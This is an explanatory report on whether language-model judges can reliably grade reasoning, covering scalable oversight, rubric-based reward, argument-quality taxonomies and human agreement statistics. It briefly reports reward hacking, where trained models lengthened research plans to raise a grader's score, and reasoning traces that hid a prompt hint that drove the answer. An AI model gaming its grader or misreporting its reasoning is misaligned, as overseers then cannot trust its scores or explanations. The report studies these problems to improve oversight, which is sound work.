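# Can Automatic Judges Reliably Assess the Quality of Model Reasoning?

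## Why AI systems are used to grade reasoning, and how a grader is tested

An automatic judge is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that scores, ranks or accepts the output of another AI system. Researchers first used these judges as a cheap substitute for human raters of summaries, translations and chatbot replies. Developers now also use them to grade reasoning, such as the steps of an argument, the design of an experiment or the case for a policy. Whether those grades can be trusted depends partly on the models and partly on what counts as good reasoning, which people did not fully agree on even before automatic judges existed.

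Some output, such as a computer program with tests or a sum with an answer key, can be checked without a judge. A research plan has no answer key. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that the ideal way to evaluate a plan would be to carry it out. But that is slow and expensive, and in medicine a bad plan could do harm before anyone learned that it was bad. Policy advice and long arguments on disputed questions are no easier to evaluate.

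People can grade reasoning instead, but they have limited time and sometimes do not understand what they are reading. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human overseer as "fast becoming the weak link" because each generation of models produces longer and more complex output to evaluate. A reader may also face an argument that they could not have produced themselves. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts from this case and observes that reading such an argument does not by itself give the reader grounds to accept it.

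Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system more capable than the overseer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to provide reliable labels, reward signals or critiques that remain effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can also mean handling many outputs. The difference matters because a judge's success at marking a million easy essays is weak evidence that it can mark essays no human could follow.

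Bowman and colleagues tested oversight with a design called sandwiching. The experimenters pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants must get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts check the answers only at the end. In a simplified version, which used existing answer keys instead of experts, people who could question an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points on specialised exam questions and on timed reading comprehension. They beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The experiment was small, with ten participants, of whom eight were included in the analysis. Like other studies in this field, it also needed known right answers to score the overseer, so conclusions about tasks that nobody can check have to be extrapolated from its results.

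### Three uses of a judge

The simplest use of a judge is to measure a model's performance. A developer runs the model on a set of tasks, the judge scores the answers, and the developer compares the average score with other models' scores. Random errors by the judge matter little here because they average out over many answers, but a consistent preference for one model's style biases the comparison.

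A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high score. For tasks without an answer key, developers increasingly have a judge score outputs against a rubric, a list of specific requirements. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes this as the way reinforcement learning has spread to tasks whose results nobody can verify directly. Goel and colleagues, working largely at Meta, used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten rubric items for each goal. One copy of a model then wrote plans, and a frozen copy graded them. Only the grader saw the rubric, which made grading easier than writing. The reward depended mainly on the share of rubric items that the plan satisfied.

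The team thought such scores "can be imperfect, so long as they are directionally correct for training". But training, unlike measurement, favours anything that raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. Raising a judge's score without improving what it should measure is called reward hacking. In early runs the plans grew much longer, and the team had to impose a length limit. Human experts, who had no part in the training, preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine-learning goals they examined. Without that check, a rising score would have shown only that the model had learned to get higher scores from its grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed produced meaningfully different trained models.

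The remaining use of a judge is to advise a person, who gives the verdict. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had an AI system and human raters check 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers for factual accuracy. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time and the average rater 75.1%. When people took over the sentences on which the AI system's confidence was low, the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and excerpts that the system had found. Showing them the system's explanation, verdict and confidence as well led them to rely on it too much.

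Shi and colleagues studied the effects of that reliance by collecting judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related items, with and without help from a model. When the model offered three candidate answers with short rationales, the raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on items the model itself got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the help instead split the task into smaller parts, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, with nearly the same drop on the items the model got wrong. The comparison is observational, so the help may not account for all of the difference. Still, average accuracy over all items can hide a loss in the ability to catch the model's errors, which is what an overseer is there to do.

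### Four things a grade might track

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the right answer by an invalid method. A judge that gives full marks is grading only the answer. That is fine if nothing else matters, but it doesn't help predict how the pupil will handle 16/65.

Cogency, the logical quality of reasoning, requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. Cogent reasoning can still reach a wrong conclusion. For example, a doctor who infers the most common cause from typical symptoms reasons well but is occasionally wrong. A judge that marks down every wrong conclusion will therefore mark down some good reasoning.

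Persuasiveness, which argumentation theorists call effectiveness, depends on the audience. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024), a survey that treats logical and rhetorical quality as separate notions, gives an example from a debate about censoring the language of *Huckleberry Finn*. The claim that Twain captured everyday midwestern speech is plainly relevant, but how persuasive it is depends on the reader. A judge that mistakes persuasiveness for cogency is a danger for oversight because it produces false positives, accepting wrong answers or flawed arguments because a person or model has expressed them well.

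Finally, a grade might measure whether the reasoning reflects how the model actually produced the answer. Many models write out a reasoning trace, a series of steps before or along with the answer, but the trace may not record what led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models frequently picked an answer because of a hint in the prompt and then wrote a trace that never mentioned the hint. In other cases, a model keeps producing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful when it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the answer, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines the term.

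A judge that reads only the text cannot directly observe whether a model's reasoning is faithful. Suppose two models write identical traces, but one model's answer depended on the steps, while the other's was fixed by a hint and the steps had no effect on it. The judge has no basis for grading the two differently. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer by a shortcut that bypasses the trace. To find the shortcut, researchers have to experiment on the model itself, for instance by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

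Text-only grading is still useful. The quality of a research plan depends on its content, whatever process produced it, and a trace that faithfully records a model's reasoning can still show that the reasoning was bad. Zhang and colleagues base their whole approach on checking an argument's content without access to the model's internals. But a high grade for cogency should not be taken as evidence about why a system did what it did.

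### Reliability and validity

Most of the evidence on judges can be grouped under two terms from measurement theory, reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if it stays consistent across repetitions, raters or irrelevant changes, and valid if it measures what it is said to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error.

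A judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, like the thermometer welded to a fixed reading that *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges by repeatedly showing them the same pairs of chatbot answers, in both orders. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts. Yet both were biased by the position of the answers, which has nothing to do with quality. The share of wins that went to the answer in a given position was 19 percentage points away from an even split for Qwen and 12.5 points away for Gemini. Most of the other judges in the study showed much less of this bias. Checking only whether the two judges repeated their verdicts would not have revealed the problem.

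Validity also requires a definition of what is being judged. *LLJ Cards* (2026) considers a judge's scores valid when they can be meaningfully interpreted in relation to the concept they are meant to assess. Researchers often leave that concept vague. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that had judges rate the "fluency" of summaries from the same standard collection. One paper used the collection's own definition but partly confused it with disfluency in speech, one made up a new definition, and one gave none. The instruction "Rate the quality of this reasoning from 1 to 10" is even vaguer, since a judge could score any of the four properties above.

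Most researchers argue that a judge is valid by showing that its scores match human ratings. But if two careful people cannot agree on which arguments are cogent, matching either person's ratings is little evidence that the judge is valid, so the first thing to measure is how much people agree with each other.

### Measuring agreement

The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because raters who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

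$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Take two raters who each label 100 arguments.

| | B: cogent | B: not cogent | Total |
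|---|---|---|---|
| **A: cogent** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **A: not cogent** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Raters A and B agree on 85 of the 100 arguments, so $p_o = 0.85$. By chance, both would say "cogent" for 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the arguments and "not cogent" for 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, which makes $p_e = 0.781$ after rounding. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. The raw agreement is high mainly because both raters say "cogent" nearly all the time. A judge that labeled every argument "cogent" without reading it would agree with rater A on 88 arguments, more than rater B does, but its kappa would be zero.

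The same raw agreement can give a different kappa. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They also agree on 85%, but one calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.69. When one label is much more common than the other, a low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless, and it helps to look at agreement on each label separately. In the table, A and B gave 25 "not cogent" labels in total, but they both gave that label to only five arguments, which account for ten of the 25. Agreement on the flawed arguments is therefore 40%, and those are the arguments an overseer most needs to find.

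Published figures for judges need the same care. Norman and colleagues report that "85% agreement" with human preferences on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The 85% figure excludes every pair that the human raters called a tie, which probably explains part of the gap.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out step by step, lifts both restrictions:

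$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. Because the calculation works on pairs of ratings, any number of raters can take part, and some can skip items. On ordered scales, larger disagreements count more. If the steps of a five-point scale are equal, the weight is the square of the distance, so a 4 against a 5 counts 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts 16. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four raters assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. It rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values. For the 100 arguments above, alpha is 0.32, almost the same as kappa.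 Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.80 before they rely on a set of ratings, and discard ratings below 0.667.

### What different studies can answer

Agreement studies compare a judge's scores with human ratings. They can show whether the judge could replace those raters on similar material, but they count mistakes shared by the judge and raters as agreement. Controlled edits avoid this problem. Researchers change only the logic of an argument, or change its wording while preserving the logic, and check whether the score changes. This shows whether the score depends on the reasoning at all, at least for the kinds of flaws researchers think to insert.

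In mathematics and a few other fields, correctness is a matter of fact, so experimenters can count how many wrong proofs or steps a judge accepts. These counts are the clearest measurements available, but they come from the tasks where people least need a judge's opinion. Debate experiments, in which two models argue against each other before a judge, test whether hearing both sides helps a weaker judge reach the right answer. Training experiments test whether a score still measures the same thing after a model has spent thousands of steps learning to raise it. Graders already used in exams, peer review and model training show how judges perform on the work that people and models submit, and who is harmed when a grade is wrong.

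## What makes an argument good: theories and taxonomies

All of these study designs need a definition of good reasoning, and the strictest one comes from classical logic. An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Proofs in geometry meet this standard. Arguments about policy, medicine and research plans rarely do, but many of them are still good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example of arguing that you should take an umbrella to work because heavy rain is forecast for this afternoon. The forecast could be wrong, so the argument as it stands is not valid, but few people would call it bad reasoning.

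The umbrella argument passes a test from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday argument. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, philosophers at the University of Windsor in Canada, introduced the test in a 1977 textbook. An argument passes if it is cogent, meaning that its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, a review of Blair's collected papers, explains that these requirements grew out of a classification of mistakes: problematic premises, irrelevant reasons and hasty conclusions.

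An argument is either valid or not, whereas premises can support a conclusion to different degrees. A valid argument can also have faults that the informal test catches. For example, an argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid but gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. An argument can also be valid with an unnecessary premise, such as the one about grain in an example Hitchcock cites from the ancient Stoics: if it is day, it is light; it is day; grain is on sale in the market; so it is light. Extra information never makes a valid argument invalid, but learning that the office is shut today would defeat the argument for the umbrella. Philosophers call arguments of this sort defeasible. Outside mathematics and programming, nearly all the reasoning that a judge grades is defeasible.

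### The 2017 taxonomy

Johnson and Blair's test covers only the logic of an argument. Rhetoric, the study of persuasion, and dialectic, the study of how people resolve disagreements by arguing, have their own criteria. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys all three traditions and merges their criteria into 15 dimensions, including three main dimensions and their eleven sub-dimensions. The main three are cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. An argument is cogent if it passes Johnson and Blair's test. It is effective if it persuades its target audience or strengthens their agreement. It is reasonable if it does enough to help resolve the issue, in a way that the audience can accept.

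| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Local acceptability | Each premise is rationally worth believing |
| | Local relevance | Each premise counts for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | The premises together give enough support to make the conclusion rational |
| **Effectiveness** | Credibility | The way the author argues makes the author worth believing |
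| | Emotional appeal | The argument stirs emotions that open the audience to it |
| | Clarity | The language is correct and mostly unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression |
| | Appropriateness | The language supports credibility and emotion, and suits the issue |
| | Arrangement | The issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order |
| **Reasonableness** | Global acceptability | The audience accepts that these arguments deserve consideration, and accepts how the author puts them |
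| | Global relevance | The argument helps people reach a conclusion on the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | The argument adequately rebuts the objections that its author could anticipate |

"Local" refers to a single argument with its premises and conclusion, and "global" to the wider dispute. An argument has high local relevance but low global relevance when its premises strongly support a conclusion that hardly matters to the dispute.

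The fifteenth dimension, overall quality, has no formula. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, describe it as a subjective weighting of the other fourteen. The taxonomy omits "strength", the word most people would use, because theorists have applied it both to arguments that persuade and to arguments that should persuade.

To test the scheme, three of the taxonomy's authors scored 320 posts from debate websites on every dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). All three agreed that 304 posts contained an argument. High scores were rarest for global sufficiency, on which only one post earned a 3 from the majority. Its author argued against a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the obvious objection about waste by pointing to compostable bottles.

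Later reviews add a fourth group of criteria, deliberative norms, which come from research on democratic discussion. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, list seven:

- rationality: participants support their arguments with solid evidence and keep to the topic;
- interactivity: they listen and respond to one another's points;
- equality: everyone has the same opportunity to take part;
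- civility: they respect other participants and see value in opposing claims;
- reference to the common good: they appeal to the welfare of the whole community;
- constructiveness: they look for solutions and common ground;
- alternative forms of communication: they can contribute through stories, testimony or humour as well as formal argument.

Most of these norms describe an exchange between people, and some cannot be observed in a text. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 collections of scored arguments and found none that covered equality. They point out that counting who spoke does not show who had the chance to speak. An automatic judge reading a transcript would have the same problem.

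### Schemes, critical questions and fallacies

It is hard to judge in the abstract whether an argument's premises are sufficient. The philosopher Douglas Walton made the question more concrete by sorting everyday arguments into argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of inference such as argument from analogy, from example or from expert opinion. A 2008 compendium by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno describes 96 schemes. Each comes with critical questions that need satisfactory answers for an argument of that pattern to hold up.

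Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, uses this method to evaluate arguments from expert opinion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the argument concludes that a claim is true because A, an authority in a field, says it is true and the claim falls within that field. The six critical questions are whether A is credible, whether A is an authority in the right field, what exactly A said that implies the claim, whether A is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether A had evidence.

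A judge that uses a checklist like this as a rubric should not deduct a point for each unanswered question because, as Hitchcock explains, Walton's questions differ in who has to answer them. Some concern conditions that the arguer must establish. Others concern possible exceptions, which the critic must show to apply. For example, an arguer who cites an expert does not have to prove that the expert took no bribes. No list can be complete either, since, as Blair argued, situations differ in ways that nobody can predict.

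Schemes also explain why a fallacy can share its form with a sound argument. Textbooks define the ad hominem fallacy as attacking an opponent instead of the opponent's arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a Danish television debate about separating church and state, in which a speaker told viewers not to listen to an opponent who wanted the separation "for his own personal sake". That fits the textbook definition, but it also alleges a conflict of interest, which is a legitimate reason for caution. Similarly, Winston Churchill's warning that the Munich Agreement would encourage further German aggression has the form of a slippery slope. Such arguments are good if they hold up under the critical questions, and the answers often depend on facts that the argument does not state. A judge that considers only form will flag sound arguments as fallacious.

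Some fallacies, such as equivocation (switching between two senses of a word) and hasty generalisation, are mistakes wherever they occur. Fallacies are also hard to place in the taxonomy, because an error in reasoning can damage an argument on any dimension. When three members of Romberg's team independently sorted the same ten papers by quality dimension, fallacies were a clear source of disagreement.

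### A worked example

Someone might argue that their city should close its centre to cars because a transport engineer who studied twelve such closures found cleaner air in ten.

A fair score for cogency on the three-point scale is 2. The premise is clearly relevant, and it is acceptable if the study exists. But ten successes out of twelve support only the claim that closure would probably clean the air, not the conclusion that the city *should* close its centre. That conclusion needs further premises about what closure would cost, who would pay and how much clean air is worth. Effectiveness also merits about a 2. The sentence is clear and the source sounds credible, though a parent of an asthmatic child will find it more persuasive than a shopkeeper who relies on passing trade. A 2 for reasonableness would be generous. The finding helps to settle part of the dispute, and the arguer discloses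 the two failures, but does not explain them or answer any objection.

The critical questions help locate the weaknesses more exactly. A transport engineer is an authority on traffic, perhaps less so on measuring air pollution, and not at all on how a city should weigh clean air against trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia criticizes a student essay on the same grounds for citing Einstein against stockpiling nuclear weapons, since expertise in physics does not extend to the politics of the bomb. Asking what the expert said exposes a related gap, since the engineer reported a finding but, as far as we can tell from the argument, recommended nothing. The argument includes evidence but omits how the engineer chose the twelve cities, whether the air was getting cleaner in comparable cities that stayed open to cars, what other experts think, and who paid for the study. A judge can notice these omissions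 by reading the argument, but would need other sources to fill them in.

If a famous actor replaces the engineer and every other word stays the same, cogency should fall to 1 or close to it, because the figures are only as reliable as the person who collected them. It is less clear which sub-dimension's score should fall. If a rater takes the premise to be "ten of the twelve closures led to cleaner air", the premise has become less acceptable. If the rater takes it to be "an actor says that ten of the twelve did", the premise is as acceptable as before, but the support it gives is now insufficient. Some philosophers would add an unstated premise, "if this actor says so, it is true". The step from the actor's word to the finding is then deductively valid, and the whole fault lies in the added premise. Two careful raters could therefore score acceptability and sufficiency differently while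 agreeing completely about what is wrong with the argument.

Local relevance should not change, since the finding, if true, bears on the closure as much as it did before. Clarity and arrangement should not change either. Reasonableness should drop a little, because a doubtful count does less to settle the dispute. Effectiveness could rise or fall, since readers who want expertise will trust the argument less, while the actor's fans may find it more convincing than the original. If a judge's cogency score rises with the actor's fame, the score is measuring persuasion. A judge that marks down every argument containing the word "actor" is also wrong, because most of the lost cogency should return if the actor has published the measurements and independent researchers have confirmed them.

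### The taxonomy as a standard for oversight

A cogent argument can have false premises as well as a false conclusion. Informal logicians replaced truth with acceptability because people in an argument often cannot establish what is true, but some of them regretted this. *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998) argues that acceptability is such a weak requirement that it may encourage relativism. Hitchcock reports the philosopher Derek Allen's way of keeping both truth and acceptability. In Allen's account, an argument is logically good if its premises are true, relevant and sufficient, and epistemically good if its audience has good reason to believe that they are. An overseer who cannot check a system's premises independently can judge only whether there is good reason to accept them. A high cogency score from such an overseer is some evidence for the conclusion but falls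 well short of verifying it.

"Acceptable" can also mean either what people do accept or what deserves acceptance. Johnson and Blair meant the latter, and the taxonomy defines local acceptability that way, but its definitions of effectiveness and reasonableness refer to the target audience. Wachsmuth and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an argument that executing murderers violates an inalienable right to life. The logic is sound enough, but some readers deny that murderers keep that right. The later survey by Wachsmuth and colleagues cites research indicating that audience characteristics, such as political and religious views, often affect persuasion more than the argument's language does. A developer who asks a judge to score reasonableness without naming an audience leaves part of the standard undefined.

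Even trained readers can differ this way. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020), three linguists rated the effectiveness of a forum post that defended censorship by arguing that people might otherwise challenge "Our Leader's beliefs". They gave it 1, 5 and 2 on a five-point scale. The linguist who gave it a 1 took the post at face value, and the one who gave it a 5 read it as irony.

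Sufficiency has no fixed threshold. Hitchcock calls it a placeholder, to be filled in according to the type of argument, its purpose and the consequences of accepting it. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts require only a balance of probabilities because their verdicts have less serious consequences. By the same reasoning, the engineer's study might justify a six-month trial closure but not the permanent removal of the roads. Blair proposed using the standards of the intellectual community to which an argument belongs, which can rise over time, as they have for the design of questionnaires. One objection is that astrologers are a community with standards too. Blair answered that a community must be able to defend its standards by argument, and Hitchcock adds that this works only if the standards for judging that defence are common to many fields. None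 of this gives developers a number to put in a rubric, so they have to decide how much support is enough for each use. A judge that isn't told will apply some threshold of its own.

### Whether raters keep logic and persuasion apart

Even if all this is true, the taxonomy's separate dimensions can still be useful, provided that raters can actually keep them separate. If a judge must score cogency and effectiveness separately, a persuasive but badly supported argument can get a 1 for cogency and a 3 for effectiveness, and the overseer will see a gap that a single overall score would hide.

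Wachsmuth and colleagues used the scores for the 304 debate posts to calculate the correlation between overall quality and each other dimension. They did this separately for each annotator, then averaged the results. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Main dimension | Correlation with overall quality | Correlations of its sub-dimensions with overall quality |
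|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.84 | Local sufficiency 0.74, local acceptability 0.66, local relevance 0.61 |
| Effectiveness | 0.81 | Arrangement 0.59, credibility 0.52, clarity 0.45, appropriateness 0.42, emotional appeal 0.30 |
| Reasonableness | 0.86 | Global acceptability 0.71, global relevance 0.70, global sufficiency 0.68 |

The main dimensions were almost as strongly correlated with each other. Cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, so either score accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the other. Effectiveness also correlated more strongly with local sufficiency (0.73) than with any of its own sub-dimensions, such as arrangement (0.54) or emotional appeal (0.31). The correlation with emotional appeal may be low partly because most posts made no use of emotion and received the middle score.

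Perhaps these annotators, who were experts on argument, found well-supported arguments persuasive. Aristotle counted good reasoning among the means of persuasion, and the taxonomy treats cogency as contributing to both effectiveness and reasonableness, so we should expect some correlation. But raters who like an argument may also give it higher scores on every dimension, and we can't rule that out because each correlation compares scores from the same person. Length may also contribute to the correlations. Wachsmuth and Werner trained a simple statistical model to predict the experts' average scores for the same posts. Always guessing the average overall score gave a mean error of 0.45 points. A model that used only length features, such as counts of words and sentences, reduced the error to 0.36, slightly better than a model with all eight types of textual feature (0.37). Length features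 alone also improved the predictions for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. A longer post has room for more reasons, so this isn't necessarily a bias, but Wachsmuth and Werner thought it cast doubt on the validity of the scores.

Raters without training seem to separate the dimensions even less. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) replaced separate scores for the eleven sub-dimensions, which its linguists had found hard to tell apart, with guiding questions such as "Are the justifications relevant to the author's point?" Raters then scored only the three main dimensions and overall quality. For debate posts, the crowd workers' scores on these four correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.96, more strongly than the linguists' scores did. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the crowd scores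 were averages of ten ratings and the linguists' of three at most, and averaging reduces the random noise that weakens correlations.

What raters mean by "overall" also depends on how the researcher words the question. Asking about speeches, for example, draws attention to persuasion. Ng and colleagues discuss another large collection, whose creators asked crowd workers which arguments they would recommend to a friend for use in a speech. When the creators had 100 of those arguments scored on the theoretical dimensions, the recommendations followed the effectiveness scores most closely. Lauscher and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole collection, using a model's predicted scores.

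## How far human annotators agree on argument quality

Experts, students and crowd workers have all rated the 320 debate posts in the Dagstuhl corpus, which Wachsmuth and colleagues collected to test their taxonomy. The posts cover 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, with ten posts on each side. Half came from the top of an earlier ranking by convincingness, and the rest were sampled from further down to include weak arguments.

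Seven of the taxonomy's authors first tested it on 20 online comments, using short guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at most 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results and expanded the guidelines considerably, and then three of them scored the corpus.

Published figures for how well the three experts agreed differ. Wachsmuth and Werner give alphas from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. These come from a table in the original 2017 paper that lists, for each dimension, the alpha of the two experts who agreed most, a qualification that Wachsmuth and Werner leave out. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) includes all three experts and gives a range of 0.17 to 0.45, with 0.38 for cogency. For appropriateness, alpha is 0.17 with all three experts and 0.36 with the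 two who agreed most. The lower range describes the corpus more fairly, since nobody can know in advance which two experts will agree.

The 2017 paper also reports that at least two of the three experts gave the same score to between 87.5% and 98% of the posts, depending on the dimension. But three people choosing at random among the three possible scores would produce a matching pair 78% of the time. All three experts agreed on cogency for 40% of the posts and on appropriateness for 17%.

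### Students and crowd workers on the same posts

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave the posts and simpler definitions to 108 undergraduates with no background in the field. For local acceptability, the students only had to decide whether the reasons "could be true". Their alpha over all dimensions was 0.37, close to the experts' 0.40, and they agreed with each other more than the experts did on most individual dimensions.

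Plain definitions may explain little of the agreement. For the 163 posts with more than three student ratings, the team kept only the three that agreed best. If five students scored a post 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, this rule would keep the three 1s and make the panel look unanimous. When Romberg and colleagues recalculated alpha for the four main scores with every student's ratings included, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.23.

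| | Closest two experts | All three experts | Students, best three ratings | All students | All crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Pooling the experts' ratings with the selected student ratings gave an alpha of 0.25, lower than for either group alone, so the groups differed by more than noise. Romberg and colleagues compared the groups' average scores for overall quality and found a typical gap of 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 3. Guessing the experts' mean score for every post would have come closer to the experts' averages, with an error of 0.45 points. Part of the gap arose because students gave more high scores than experts, but the two sets of averages were also almost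 unrelated.

The crowd workers' ratings come from *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017). The team paid 102 people ten cents a rating and collected ten ratings for each post. The average of the ten agreed with the experts' average at 0.43 for overall quality and 0.27 for cogency, and the team concluded that the crowd did almost as well as the experts. But individual workers agreed little, as the last column of the table shows. Five ratings per post were also clearly too few. When the team split the ratings into two sets of five per post, one set's average agreed with the experts on cogency at 0.38 and the other's at 0.05.

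### Larger collections

Lauscher and colleagues built GAQCorpus with the writing-software company Grammarly. It contains 5,285 texts from question-and-answer forums, debate forums and restaurant reviews. Linguists and crowd workers rated the texts with the four-score scheme described earlier, which the team chose after more than a dozen pilot studies.

To test the new instructions, the team had a fresh crowd rate 200 of the Dagstuhl posts. The crowd's average now agreed with the experts at 0.46 for cogency, up from 0.27 in the earlier crowd study. Effectiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.48, reasonableness from 0.33 to 0.48 and overall quality from 0.43 to 0.55. (Lauscher and colleagues list the earlier figures for effectiveness and reasonableness as 0.38 and 0.13, which don't match the original table and look like a copying error.)

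The improvement did not carry over to all of the new material. Agreement between the linguists' and the crowd's averages was 0.42 to 0.53 on the question-and-answer forums, 0.31 to 0.33 on the reviews and only 0.11 to 0.21 on the debate forums. Ng and colleagues suggest that their debate posts were more complex than the Dagstuhl ones, many of which are a single sentence.

IBM's collection is larger and its task simpler. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) gathered 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, each at most 210 characters long. Ten crowd workers read each argument and answered the yes-or-no question described earlier, whether they would recommend it to a friend for use in a speech. They also marked which side the argument was on. Average kappa was 0.83 for side and 0.12 for quality. The team had selected 600 workers with a good record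 of agreeing with others on its past tasks, and it removed anyone who failed more than a fifth of the hidden test questions.

Most collections come with much less information about their raters. Of the 103 that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, 45 give no information about the annotators' backgrounds, and only 24 include individual labels. Outsiders cannot repeat the kind of recalculation that lowered the student figures for the other 79. Over 85% of the collections include English, and just five chose annotators to balance characteristics such as gender or political ideology. Human agreement on argument quality has therefore mostly been measured among people who rated English texts and about whom we know little else.

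### Why annotators disagree

Some alphas are low partly because alpha, like kappa, can be low when one score is much more common than the rest. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated the coherence of justifications from 0 to 10. Alpha was −0.04, but their scores differed by less than half a point on average. In the Dagstuhl corpus, the majority score for global sufficiency was 1 for 231 of the 304 arguments. All three experts agreed more often on this dimension than on any other, yet its alpha was only 0.17. Skewed scores can't fully explain the low alphas in the corpus, though, because on every dimension the experts were unanimous on fewer than half of the arguments.

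Another explanation is that the guidelines are too vague. The gains from rewriting the instructions for the Dagstuhl posts support this. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), a study of peer reviews, supports it too. When experts rated 30 reviews under an existing set of twelve criteria, alpha averaged 0.18. Under a new guideline, it averaged 0.55 on three of six criteria. The study gives a different statistic for the other three, so the improvement may not extend to them.

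IBM's yes-or-no question was simple but imprecise, because each worker had to decide how good an argument must be before they would recommend it. The IBM result is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. Making a question more precise can also make the answers less useful. Raters told to count the sources an argument cites would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would be poor evidence of whether the sources support the conclusion.

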